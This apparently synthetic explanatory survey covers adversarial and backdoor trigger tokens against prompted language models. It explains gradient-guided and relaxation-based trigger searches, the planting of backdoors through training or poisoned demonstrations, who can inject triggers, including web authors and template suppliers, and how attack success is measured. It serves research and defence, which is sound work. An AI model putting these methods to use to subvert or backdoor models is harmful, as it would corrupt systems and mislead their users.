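# Sensitivity of Prompted and In-Context Learning Language Models to Adversarial Trigger Tokens

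## What is a trigger token, and what is a prompted model?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. People often use one by prompting it, which means describing a task in the input text and taking the model's continuation as the answer. Prompting needs no further training, so it saves computation and lets people use the same model for many tasks. But the answer then depends on the exact wording of the input, sometimes including a few words unrelated to the task. An adversarial trigger is a short string of such words, often meaningless to a person, that someone has found by searching for text that changes the model's output. Research on these triggers began with models trained for a single task, and its findings may not carry over to models that only receive a prompt.

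### One task, four ways

In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) tested four ways of having a model decide whether a film review, such as "No reason to watch it.", is positive or negative. They used SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, and RoBERTa-large, a model that had learned to fill in blanks in sentences during its initial training (pre-training).

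In zero-shot prompting, the researcher adds "It was ___." after the review and has the model fill in the blank. If the model gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible", the answer is positive. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change. In-context learning works the same way, except that the prompt also contains demonstrations, which are reviews with the blank already filled in. Gao and colleagues put 32 demonstrations in the prompt, also without changing any weights.

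Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the added sentence and the blank but trains all the weights on labelled reviews, here 16 per class, to make the right word more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning drops the added sentence, puts a randomly initialized classification layer on top of the model, and trains that layer together with the rest of the model.

| Way of using the model | Weights that change for the task | Where someone could insert text at the time of use | Accuracy on SST-2 |
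|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | The review, the wording around it | 83.6% |
| In-context learning | None | The review, the wording around it, the demonstrations | 84.8% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | All | The review, the wording around it (though training has fitted the model to that wording) | 92.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All, plus a new layer | The review | 81.4% with 32 training examples, 95.0% with the full training set |

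The fixed wording and layout around each input is the template. Liu (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, describes it as a function that turns an input into a text with unfilled slots, which the language model then fills. With a template, the probability of a class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{M(y)} \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{M(y')} \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

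where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector that the model computes at the blank, $M(y)$ is the word that stands for the class ("great" or "terrible"), and $\mathbf{w}$ is the model's own output vector for that word, left over from pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces these output vectors with the new layer, which for two classes adds 2,048 weights that have no history. So a prompted classifier answers through the same machinery that predicts words in general, and text that disturbs word prediction has a direct route to the answer. A fine-tuned classifier has at least partly replaced that route.

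"Prompted model" covers the first two rows of the table. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized prompting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, typically giving it 10 to 100 demonstrations. They used "in-context learning" broadly, for conditioning on an instruction, demonstrations or both. The narrower sense, in which the prompt must contain demonstrations, is more useful for studying triggers because demonstrations are an extra place to put one. A prompted model's weights are usually called "frozen", meaning that nobody changes them for the particular task. The model may still have had training beyond word prediction, since developers of chat models train them to follow instructions before release.

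### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model then converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and does all later computation on these vectors.

That makes it possible to apply calculus to text. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from some desired answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the loss fastest. Users can enter only whole tokens, not slightly changed embeddings, but the gradient still gives an estimate of which replacement token would change the output most. Many searches for triggers rely on this estimate.

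### Rewordings, adversarial triggers and backdoor triggers

Three different things can make a prompted model change its answer after a small edit, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The mildest change is an ordinary rewording that a careful person might make without meaning to cause an error. Gao and colleagues tried several templates for a task on pairs of sentences and fine-tuned the model separately with each one. Replacing a question mark with a full stop lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 76.2%, and swapping the two sentences instead lowered it to 62.9%.

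An adversarial trigger is found by searching for tokens that happen to have a large effect on an unmodified model. A backdoor trigger is a string chosen in advance, and the model responds to it because someone tampered with the training or the demonstrations. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes a similar distinction in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, where an adversarial example is a modified input that causes an error at deployment time, while a backdoor pattern affects only a model that has already been poisoned.

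In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built both kinds of trigger and tested them on RoBERTa-large models after prompt-based fine-tuning. For the backdoor, they continued the model's pre-training on 30,000 ordinary sentences with an added loss term that forced the vector at the blank towards a preset value whenever one of six rare tokens appeared. The link between token and vector survived later fine-tuning on tasks unknown to the attacker. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to that of an untampered model, so a routine test would not reveal the backdoor. For the adversarial triggers, they left the model unchanged and searched for short phrases that made it worse at filling blanks in plain text.

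Averaged over six datasets, the backdoor triggers succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the best adversarial triggers, which were five tokens long, succeeded 49.9% of the time. Both figures cover only inputs that the model had classified correctly, and an attempt counted as a success if any one of several triggers changed the answer. This generous rule makes the 49.9% higher than the rate for a single trigger would be. A gap is still expected, because the backdoor attacker creates the weakness, while someone searching for adversarial triggers can only use weaknesses left by pre-training.

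Planting a trigger also leaves evidence in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for recovering planted phrases from a fine-tuned model. On a small model with six different phrases, the method's top candidate was part of the true phrase in all six cases under two of the reference settings, and in four of six under another. An adversarial trigger leaves no such trace because nobody altered the weights to create it.

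An attacker can, however, plant a backdoor without access to the weights. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, planted one in the demonstrations given to a frozen model, assuming the attacker controls how they are assembled. The string is still a backdoor trigger, because its effect comes from the planted examples and not from a search.

### Universal triggers and the 2019 result

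A searcher can tailor a trigger to one input or look for one that works on many. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the second kind. Write $f$ for the model, $t$ for an input, $t_{adv}$ for the added tokens, $\tilde{y}$ for the answer that the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. An input-specific attack looks for tokens that make $f(t_{adv}; t)$ equal $\tilde{y}$ for a single $t$. A universal trigger minimises the loss on average over a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of inputs:

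$$\underset{t_{adv}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

"Universal" means less here than it usually does. A universal trigger works across inputs, originally those from one dataset, but need not succeed on every one. Later work also uses the term for triggers that work across several tasks at once.

Their best-known result concerns SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Three models had an average accuracy of 89.94% on the entailment pairs, but adding one chosen word before the second sentence reduced this to 0.55%. Some of the effective words were negations, which might change the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. Others had no negative sense and still left accuracy below 2%, so negation does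 not explain the effect. The attack was much weaker on pairs whose correct answer was contradiction, where the best trigger words lowered the three models' accuracy by only about 8, 18 and 19 percentage points on average.

On other tasks the effects were large but less complete. Adding one trigger word to the front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%, three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words cut it to 13%. The team also searched for text that would make a reading-comprehension model answer any "why" question with a fixed phrase. This text worked on 31.6% of "why" questions when tested on the model used in the search. The 72% in the paper's abstract appears to come from a shortened version of the trigger, tested on a second model.

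None of these were prompted models, because they received no instruction or template. The team attacked classifiers and question-answering models that had learned their task from thousands of labelled examples. Most of these designs predate the general use of pre-trained language models for classification. They were not fine-tuned models in the present sense, since the task-specific network was trained from scratch on top of ready-made word vectors.

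The exception was the text generator, GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues used its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, exactly as OpenAI had released it, and searched for six tokens that would make racist continuations likely. Of 100 samples generated with the trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The most suggestive of the six tokens produced such statements in only 2 of 100 samples when used alone, so the effect depended on the combination. GPT-2 is the model in the 2019 work that most resembles a prompted model, since its weights were frozen and only the input steered its output. But it had no task with right answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a trigger reduces a prompted model's accuracy.

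More recent evidence suggests that the original method does not transfer directly to current models. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, tested it as a baseline on four instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks. The average score rose by 0.4 points, and changes on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 5.3, which looks more like noise than damage. But a newer search method in the same study caused heavy losses on the same models, so this result does not mean that current models are immune to triggers.

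### Who could insert a trigger, and with what access

Inserting a trigger is possible because a language model receives all its input as one stream of text. As NIST points out, instructions and data do not arrive through separate channels, so text that an application treats as data can affect the model like an instruction. Several parties contribute to the stream, and they differ in what they control and what they can see.

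The user writes part of the prompt directly, a capability NIST calls query access. The user submits text and sees the output, and some services also return token probabilities. A user knows the input in advance, so an input-specific trigger is enough.

A document's author has less information to work with. Many applications fetch web pages or files and paste them into the prompt, and whoever can edit those sources has what NIST calls resource control. This person usually cannot see the user's request and may never have queried the model, so universal triggers matter most here. Web authors already write text aimed at models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) grouped 15,300 validated strings of this kind into 363 shared wordings. Site operators accounted for 78.4% of the injections, third-party content such as job postings for 20.1%, and user comments and similar content for 1.4%.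 These appear to be readable instructions rather than optimised tokens, so the numbers are evidence that people use this channel, but not that anyone uses it for triggers.

The supplier of a prompt has a stronger position. Most applications place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a chain in which the model developer's instructions take precedence over the deploying company's, which take precedence over the user's. Prompt text also spreads by copying. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied website chatbots and found that 76% of the system prompts contained more than four-fifths of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. A few tokens in a popular template could reach many applications whose operators never examined them. Chat models also use a chat template, which formats system and user messages before the model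 processes them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) argues for controls on who writes these templates and where they come from, because they sit above user input.

None of these three parties needs to change any weights. A model's supplier can change them, and could therefore plant a backdoor during training.

Finding a trigger and using it also require different access to the model. Wallace and colleagues searched in a white-box setting, where they needed the model's gradients and hence its weights, but anyone could paste in the resulting trigger afterwards. Wu and colleagues assumed less access. Their searcher sees next-token probabilities but no gradients from the model under attack, and may add only one short span to the text visible to the user. Anyone can meet either condition by downloading an open-weight model. With a closed model, an outsider must search using only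 queries, or find a trigger on an open model and hope that it transfers. Wallace and colleagues reported that their triggers transferred to some degree.

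## How are trigger tokens found?

Even with full access to a model's weights, nobody can find the best trigger by trying every possibility. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token triggers. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about ten trillion years, and finding a universal trigger would take even longer because each candidate must be tested on many inputs.

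Gradient descent works directly on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a prompt can contain only whole tokens. Search methods have two main ways to handle this. They can use the gradient to shortlist whole tokens, or they can optimise a mixture of tokens and convert it into real ones at the end.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The shortlist method comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to change single characters in news articles. Wallace and colleagues later adapted it to universal triggers.

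Suppose the search tries to raise the loss on the correct answer. Write $\mathcal{L}(e)$ for the loss as a function of the embedding $e$ at one trigger position, with everything else held fixed. If another token with embedding $e'$ takes that position, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(e') = \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)\cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}(e'-e)^\top H\,(e'-e) + \dots$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $e$ and the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves. Dropping everything after the linear term leaves the first-order estimate:

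$$\mathcal{L}(e') - \mathcal{L}(e) \approx (e' - e)\cdot g$$

Scoring the candidates takes little compute because $g$ is the same for all of them. One forward pass (running the model on the input) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give $g$, and each token in the vocabulary then needs only a dot product. For a universal trigger, the search averages $g$ over a batch of inputs. Wallace and colleagues lowered the loss on a chosen wrong answer instead of raising the loss on the correct one, so they looked for the lowest scores. The two goals are equivalent when there are only two classes.

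In a toy example, a sentiment classifier with two-dimensional embeddings correctly labels a review as positive, with a filler token at the trigger position. The filler token's embedding is $e = (1, 0)$, the gradient is $g = (0.5, -1)$, and three other tokens are available.

| Candidate $e'$ | $e' - e$ | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | Not tested |
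| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 + 1 = +1.0 | +0.2 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 + 0 = +0.5 | +0.6 |

The token at (1, −1) is the best replacement according to the estimate. But when the search re-runs the model with each of the two promising tokens, the one at (2, 0) raises the loss three times as much, which can decide whether the attack works. If the loss starts at 0.3, the model initially gives "positive" a probability of about 74%. The token at (1, −1) lowers this to 61%, and the answer stays positive, while the token at (2, 0) lowers it to 41% and flips the answer to negative.

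Both replacements move the embedding by a distance of 1, so distance doesn't explain the error. Towards (1, −1), the loss rises steeply at first and then levels off, while towards (2, 0) it rises almost in a straight line. A gradient measured at the starting point doesn't capture this curvature. Replacing a whole token is a large move, so such errors are to be expected, and a search has to re-test its best candidates.

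### The search loop

Wallace and colleagues built the estimate into a loop:

1. Fill all trigger positions with a neutral token and attach the trigger to a batch of inputs.
2. Compute the gradient at the first position and score the whole vocabulary with the first-order estimate.
3. Keep the *k* candidates with the best scores.
4. Put each candidate into the trigger, re-run the model and record the true loss on the batch.
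5. Keep the *b* best sequences and move to the next position. After the last position, start again with a new batch, until the loss stops improving.

Beam search keeps several sequences at once, and the beam size *b* is the number it keeps. With a beam size of one, the search is greedy. A larger beam can help when a token isn't the best choice on its own but combines well with tokens chosen later.

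One sweep through a five-token trigger, with 20 candidates per position and a beam size of one, takes 105 forward and 5 backward passes per batch. Testing every single-token replacement exactly would take 250,000 forward passes.

For sentiment triggers, Wallace and colleagues found that re-testing more candidates greatly improved results, while a wider beam made little or no difference, though it did matter for their attacks on reading comprehension. Ebrahimi and colleagues found beam search clearly better than greedy search for a classifier. Their method ranks a series of changes by adding up their estimated effects and doesn't re-test every candidate, so a wider beam may have made up for some ranking errors.

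*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search loop to find tokens that make a frozen prompted model more accurate. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large scored 85.2% with a handwritten template and 91.4% with the tokens the search found. *PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) reversed the objective. With five tokens chosen to cause errors, the same model scored 33.0% on SST-2, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. It scored 89.8% in the paper's own run with tokens chosen to help.

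Shi and colleagues also compared beam search with a variant that picks the next position at random. Beam search reduced accuracy more on SST-2, but the random variant reduced it more on two other review datasets, to 43.2% and 42.0%, compared with 49.7% and 46.9% for beam search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to beam search, because the random variant's final tokens were the ones with the lowest accuracy on the test data, while beam search's were selected on training data. Shin and colleagues were more careful, proposing candidates on one batch, re-testing them on another, choosing the final prompt on withheld data and measuring accuracy on a separate test set.

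In an easy setting, testing candidate tokens on the true loss may contribute more than using the gradient to choose them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of finding three-token triggers to attack a sentiment classifier. Without a trigger, the classifier labelled 91.0% of positive reviews correctly. The gradient-guided search cut this to 8.6%, while drawing tokens at random and keeping those with the best true loss cut it to 11.3%. A third method, which took a small step along the gradient and then switched to the token with the nearest embedding, cut it only to 68.0%.

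However, these searches could use sentiment words, and most of the triggers they found contained some. Even a handwritten trigger that repeated one negative word cut accuracy to 37.8%. A person might also read a review differently after a string of insults, so many of these "errors" are debatable. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words from their search for this reason. Negation causes a similar problem. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a one-token search against a model that judges claims, in which the most potent triggers were often negation words. A search must exclude such tokens for its results to count as errors, and excluding more tokens makes the search harder.

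### Searching over mixtures of tokens

The alternative to a shortlist is to make text temporarily continuous. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) did this in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* by giving each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeding the model the weighted average of the token embeddings. A small change in the probabilities changes this average only slightly, so ordinary gradient descent works. They used the method to rewrite one input at a time.

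Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, applied the idea to universal triggers for three small prompted models, all of them frozen. Their triggers are suffixes of 4, 6 or 10 tokens that come after the input and before the words that introduce the answer. The search adjusts a table of numbers $W$, with one row per position in the suffix and one column per token. At position $k$, token $v$ gets the weight

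$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v} + n_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u} \exp\big((W_{k,u} + n_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

and the model receives the mixture $\sum_v P_{k,v}E_v$, where $E_v$ is the token's embedding. The random numbers $n_{k,v}$ come from the Gumbel distribution. It has the useful property that choosing the token with the highest $W_{k,v} + n_{k,v}$ is the same as drawing a token at random with the probabilities that $W$ implies. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture is to such a draw. At a low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one token, and at a high temperature many tokens share it.

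At each step, the search runs the model on the mixture, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ and updates $W$. The search excludes label words, since a suffix could otherwise include an answer. At the end, the search removes the noise and takes the token with the highest value in each row.

This final rounding is the weak point of the method. In the toy example, an equal mixture of (1, −1) and (2, 0) has the embedding (1.5, −0.5), and the loss there may be high even if it is low for each token alone. Soor and colleagues lowered the temperature only from 1.0 to 0.9, and an extra term in their objective rewarded spread-out weights, so little in the procedure pushed the mixture towards single tokens before rounding. As a safeguard, Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts from the finished distribution and tested them one by one until the model made a mistake.

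Converting tokens to text can cause another mismatch, because software may split the resulting text into different tokens. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens, and they calculated their results after splitting the text again.

Soor and colleagues also corrected for the model's prior preference among the labels. A model may favour "yes" over "no" before it has received any question. They therefore measured the loss on a label twice, once with the full prompt and suffix and once with only the words that introduce the answer, and subtracted the second value from the first:

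$$\text{calibrated loss} = -\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, suffix, prefix}) + \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{prefix})$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% from the prefix alone and 90% with the question included. The calibrated loss is then −0.41. If a suffix brings the probability back to 60%, the calibrated loss rises to 0, which means the question no longer makes the correct answer more likely.

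The subtraction makes results easier to compare across labels, but it probably helps the search less than the paper implies. The subtracted term does not depend on the suffix, so for a label with one spelling it shifts the loss by a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged. The subtraction can affect the search only because Soor and colleagues combine several spellings of each label, such as "yes" and "YES", and it changes how much each spelling counts. The formula for their full objective also gives the calibrated loss the wrong sign for an attack. This looks like a slip, since the text says training maximised that loss.

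On Qwen2-1.5B, a small instruction-trained model, the four-token suffix found by the relaxation lowered zero-shot accuracy on SST-2 by 17 percentage points from 91%. The team's versions of the searches by Wallace and colleagues and by Shin and colleagues did not lower it. But on a paraphrase task with four demonstrations in the prompt, the Wallace-style search lowered accuracy by 41 points, more than the relaxation's 37.

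The older method may also not have had a fair test. Soor and colleagues describe a version that updates the embeddings and moves to the nearest tokens, instead of scoring the whole vocabulary with the first-order estimate. Wallace and colleagues had tried a similar variant and dropped it because it converged more slowly. Soor and colleagues' version is also close to the method that did so badly in Arockiaraj and colleagues' comparison. Soor and colleagues' experiment shows that mixtures can find effective suffixes for prompted models, but it is weaker evidence that they beat a well-implemented discrete search.

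### Making triggers read naturally

Searches that only maximise errors tend to produce gibberish, which a reader or a simple filter can spot. One remedy is to add a fluency term to the objective. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{sem}(t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{sem}(t) = -\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

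where $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is lower when the model makes more errors, $L$ is the length of the trigger and $p$ is the model's probability for each trigger token given the ones before it. The weight $\alpha$ sets the trade-off. Suppose one trigger has an attack term of −2.0 and a fluency term of −0.01, and another has −1.8 and −0.30. With $\alpha = 0$ the search prefers the first trigger. With $\alpha = 1$ the totals are −2.01 and −2.10, so it prefers the more fluent one.

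The fluency term covers only the trigger, because the same universal trigger is used with every input and so can't be tailored to the text around it.

Xu and Wang searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large and tested them on versions of the model that had undergone prompt-based fine-tuning. On each of six datasets, the best triggers changed the answers for more than 70% of the inputs that these versions had classified correctly. On every dataset, some positive value of $\alpha$ gave a higher success rate than $\alpha = 0$. This is surprising, because a fluency requirement can only restrict the search. The likely reasons are that the search is imperfect and that Xu and Wang could pick the best of several values of $\alpha$. Fluent triggers may also carry over better from the text used in the search to the actual tasks.

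ChatGPT judged LinkPrompt's triggers more natural than ones found without the fluency term in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and trigger length. But that is an easy standard to meet, and Xu and Wang acknowledge that people still found LinkPrompt's triggers unnatural.

Arockiaraj and colleagues used stricter rules, allowing only certain sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalising triggers that GPT-2 found improbable. Requiring fluency weakened the attack only slightly. The best triggers left accuracy on negative reviews at 12.1%, compared with 9.3% for the unrestricted search. Random candidates under the same rules left it at 27.1%, so the gradient seems to help more when fewer sequences are allowed.

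Fluency is harder to build into a search over token mixtures. Guo and colleagues computed a fluency penalty on the mixture itself, so its gradient could guide the search. Soor and colleagues computed the penalty after rounding the mixture to actual tokens. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the penalty as they describe it could not guide the search, and their suffixes were incoherent.

### How the methods compare

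| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Naturalness | Dependence on the random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with re-testing | Loss or label probabilities | One forward pass per batch for each trigger tried | Low, unless the search adds rules | High, since the result depends on which tokens come up |
| Gradient shortlist with re-testing (Wallace and colleagues) | Weights | One forward and one backward pass per position, plus one forward pass per candidate | Low | Low in their tests, where different starts reached similar losses |
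| Shortlist with a fluency term (Xu and Wang) | Weights | The same, plus a fluency score for each candidate | Better, but still unnatural to people | Unclear, as the search begins from random tokens |
| Mixtures with rounding (Soor and colleagues) | Weights | One forward and one backward pass per training step | Low | Unclear, as both the starting values and the noise are random |

Searches from different starting points reached similar losses, which Wallace and colleagues took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. If so, a search does not need to find the best one, which helps explain why such rough methods work.

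Compute per step can be a misleading guide to the total compute a method needs. A universal search runs once for all inputs, while Guo and colleagues needed about 20 seconds for each text they altered. Choosing the settings can also take more compute than any single search. Shin and colleagues tested different settings on SST-2 for two days on eight GPUs.

Searches without gradients can also be more selective than random testing. For example, the 2026 method by Wu and colleagues uses the model's preferred first token to guide the search. A search can also target the demonstrations instead of added tokens.

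### Why a failed search does not show robustness

A successful trigger proves that a weakness exists, because anyone can re-run the model and check the error. When a search fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a trigger. In the toy example, the search never tested the token at (0, 1), because its estimated effect was −1.5. The estimate for (1, −1) was off by 0.8. If the estimate for (0, 1) were off by 2.5 in the other direction, that token would be the strongest candidate.

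Searching one position at a time can also miss tokens that work only in combination. Suppose two tokens have no effect separately but raise the loss by 2 together. A greedy search that tries either token first finds no improvement and drops it. A wider beam can find the pair only if it happens to keep one of the two tokens.

Stronger searches have repeatedly found errors that weaker ones missed. An earlier attack that used only queries reduced the accuracy of BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, to 10.6% on a set of news articles, while Guo and colleagues' gradient-based method reduced it to 2.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples to make it more robust, using a simplified search to generate the examples faster. The full beam search still succeeded 69.3% of the time, down from 98.2% without this training, so testing only with the simplified search would have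 overstated the classifier's robustness.

The computing budget also affects how well an attack does, and can change which of two attacks does better. *TextGrad* (2022) reports that its attack success rate rose with the number of optimisation steps. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), an older attack found many errors early but then levelled off, and a search that could backtrack overtook it after a few hundred model runs.

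Restrictions on the allowed changes can have an even larger effect. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) reports that a greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of film reviews with constraints on its word replacements and on 100% without them. The unconstrained search also used about 1,100 queries per review, compared with 35 for the constrained one. Constraints are often reasonable because they keep the correct answer from changing, but a low success rate then applies only to the changes they allow.

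Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, worked out when a failed search is evidence of robustness. They studied paraphrases of a single text, not universal triggers, and treated small changes in wording as movements in a $q$-dimensional space. If every point in the relevant region is within a distance $\delta$ of a tested candidate, a failed search implies robustness to slightly smaller changes than those tested. The result relies on a linear approximation of the model near the original text.

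The number of random candidates needed to meet this condition grows in proportion to $\delta^{-q}\log(1/\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.1$, ignoring a constant factor, that is about 230 candidates in two dimensions and 2 × 10³² in 32 dimensions, a dimensionality that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used in their own experiments. A search along the single most damaging direction needs far fewer candidates, but the searcher must already know that direction. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure, rather than as evidence of general robustness.

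Very short triggers can be tested exhaustively. Trying every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary on 1,000 inputs takes 50 million forward passes, which is feasible for a small model. If no token changes an answer, the model is robust to one added token at that position, in that template and on those inputs. The same test for two-token triggers would take 2.5 trillion passes.

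## How is sensitivity measured?

Once a search has produced a trigger, researchers can measure the damage it does in several common ways, which can give quite different values for the same experiment. To compare two studies, a reader needs to know which measure each one used and the denominator of each percentage.

### Counting broken answers

Suppose a prompted model answers $N$ inputs and gets $C$ of them right. With a trigger added, it gets $B$ of those $C$ inputs wrong, and it happens to get right $G$ inputs that it had previously got wrong. Clean accuracy is $a = C/N$, accuracy with the trigger is $a_t = (C - B + G)/N$, and three measures follow:

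$$\text{accuracy drop} = a - a_t = \frac{B-G}{N}, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a - a_t}{a} = \frac{B-G}{C}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{B}{C}$$

If a model answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and a trigger makes 50 of those answers wrong but happens to correct 5 of the other 10, accuracy falls from 90% to 45%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (50 − 5) / 100 | 45 percentage points |
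| Relative drop | (50 − 5) / 90 | 50% |
| Attack success rate, among answers that were right before | 50 / 90 | 55.6% |

The relative drop helps when models differ in ability, since a 45-point drop removes half the correct answers of a model that starts at 90% accuracy and nearly all those of a model that starts at 50%. The success rate ignores wrong answers that the trigger happens to correct, so it better measures how many answers an attacker can spoil. The gap between the measures can be much larger than in this example. If a model gets 60 of 100 inputs right and a trigger breaks 20 of those and fixes 20 others, accuracy stays at 60%, but the success rate is 33.3%.

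When an attacker wants one particular output $\tilde{y}$, the model may sometimes produce it anyway. The relevant quantity is then the change in the success rate against the untriggered input:

$$\Delta_{\tilde{y}} = P\big(f(t_{adv}; x) = \tilde{y}\big) - P\big(f(x) = \tilde{y}\big)$$

If a model calls 70% of reviews negative with the trigger and 45% without it, the trigger accounts for 25 percentage points. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a high baseline in an evaluation of attempts to make chat models comply with requests they should refuse. In that evaluation, 31% to 52% of the requests counted as successes even when unaltered. Many of the requests were harmless, so answering them was not a failure.

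### Comparing with random tokens

Any inserted text may disturb a model, even if no one searched for it. A random-token control measures this effect by inserting the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the same position. In Xu and colleagues' control, triggers made of five random words reached 17.7%, compared with an average of 49.9% for their best five-token triggers, so roughly a third of the headline figure could be reached without searching. On film reviews, the control reached 33.0%, compared with 62.6% for the optimised triggers.

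Random control words can come even closer to matching optimised ones. In an experiment by Arockiaraj and colleagues on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the 2019 work, a model had 91.0% accuracy on one group of pairs. Optimised single words cut this to about 0.1% or less, and words from a random baseline cut it to 0.6% and 0.2%. On another group, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 66.7% and 66.1% with the random words, and to 66.1% and 59.5% with the optimised ones. Arockiaraj and colleagues may have chosen these random words as they did in their sentiment experiment, by keeping the most damaging of many draws. If so, the baseline is a crude search, and a single word drawn at random might do much less damage.

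### Two ways that a rate can mislead

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of three triggers changed the answer. Suppose that each trigger independently flips a share $p$ of answers. With $K$ triggers, the reported rate is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If three random triggers each independently flip 6% of answers, and a study counts an answer as flipped when any of them succeeds, the reported rate is $1 - 0.94^3 = 16.9\%$, nearly three times the rate for one trigger. The same inflation occurs when a study samples many answers to one prompt and counts any success. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an event with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of happening at least once in 392 attempts. They found a published study that compared one method's best-of-392 rate with another's single-attempt rate.

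The formula cannot be used to recover the single-trigger rate from the three-trigger rate, because real triggers are not independent. The 49.9% would correspond to an average of 16.6% per trigger if the three never worked on the same inputs, and to 49.9% for each if they always did. Xu and colleagues also gave the random control three tries, so the comparison with it is fair, but neither figure measures the effect of a single trigger.

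Overall accuracy can also hide a trigger's complete control over a model's answers. Suppose a model correctly classifies 45 of 50 positive reviews and 45 of 50 negative ones. If a trigger makes it answer "negative" every time, accuracy falls from 90% only to 50%, because all 50 negative reviews are now classified correctly.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
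| No trigger | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trigger that forces "negative" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Trigger that makes answers random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a trigger forces the same label on every input in a balanced two-label task, accuracy falls only to 50%, and the success rate among previously correct answers is also just 50%, even though the attacker controls every output. A trigger that merely scrambled the answers would produce the same overall accuracy. Only per-class accuracy distinguishes the two cases. It matters more when there are more classes, since a forced answer on a balanced four-label task leaves 25% accuracy. The 2019 figure of 0.55% on SNLI is a per-class accuracy, covering only the entailment pairs.

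### Confidence and spread

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it misses a trigger that brings the model close to a mistake. Soor and colleagues therefore also reported a calibrated log-likelihood of the right label. It is their calibrated loss with the sign reversed, adding up the probabilities of all accepted spellings $S(y)$ of label $y$:

$$\ell_{cal}(y \mid x) = \log \sum_{s \in S(y)} p(s \mid x) \;-\; \log \sum_{s \in S(y)} p(s \mid \text{answer prefix only})$$

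They averaged this over the test inputs and reported how it changed when they added a suffix. The second term cancels out of that change, leaving only the change in the right label's log-probability.

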